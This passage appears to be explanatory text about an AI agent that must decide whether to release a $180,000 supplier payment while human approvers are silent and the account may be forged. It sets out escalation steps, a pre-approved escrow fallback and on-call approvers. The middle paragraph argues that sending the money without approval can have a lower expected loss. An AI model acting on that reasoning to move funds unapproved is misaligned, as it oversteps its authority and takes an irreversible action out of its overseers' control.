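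The agent must never treat silence as approval of the payment to the supplier. It requests approval on day 15, and the request goes to a named deputy on day 18. On day 22 it goes to the head of the legal department, who can also ask the supplier for a written extension. If late payment costs 8% interest a year, each day of waiting costs about $39, so holding the payment is better than risking $180,000.

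Some agreements impose much larger penalties for late payment. Suppose the supplier could revive its original claim for $400,000 if the payment is late, costing the company an extra $220,000. A payment to a forger would lose $180,000 and still leave the company late. Sending the money without approval would then have a lower expected loss than holding it if the chance of paying the wrong account was below 55%. An agent that always held the payment could lose the company more money than one that sent it.

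The company can avoid this choice by arranging a safe fallback when it signs the agreement. The two sides could agree that a transfer to a particular escrow account, run by a neutral third party, counts as payment on time. The lawyer and a finance employee would verify the account and approve the transfer in advance. If nobody has answered by day 28, ordinary software sends the $180,000 there, and the third party holds it until both sides confirm where it should go. If the supplier won't accept this clause, the company needs approvers on call for the last few days.
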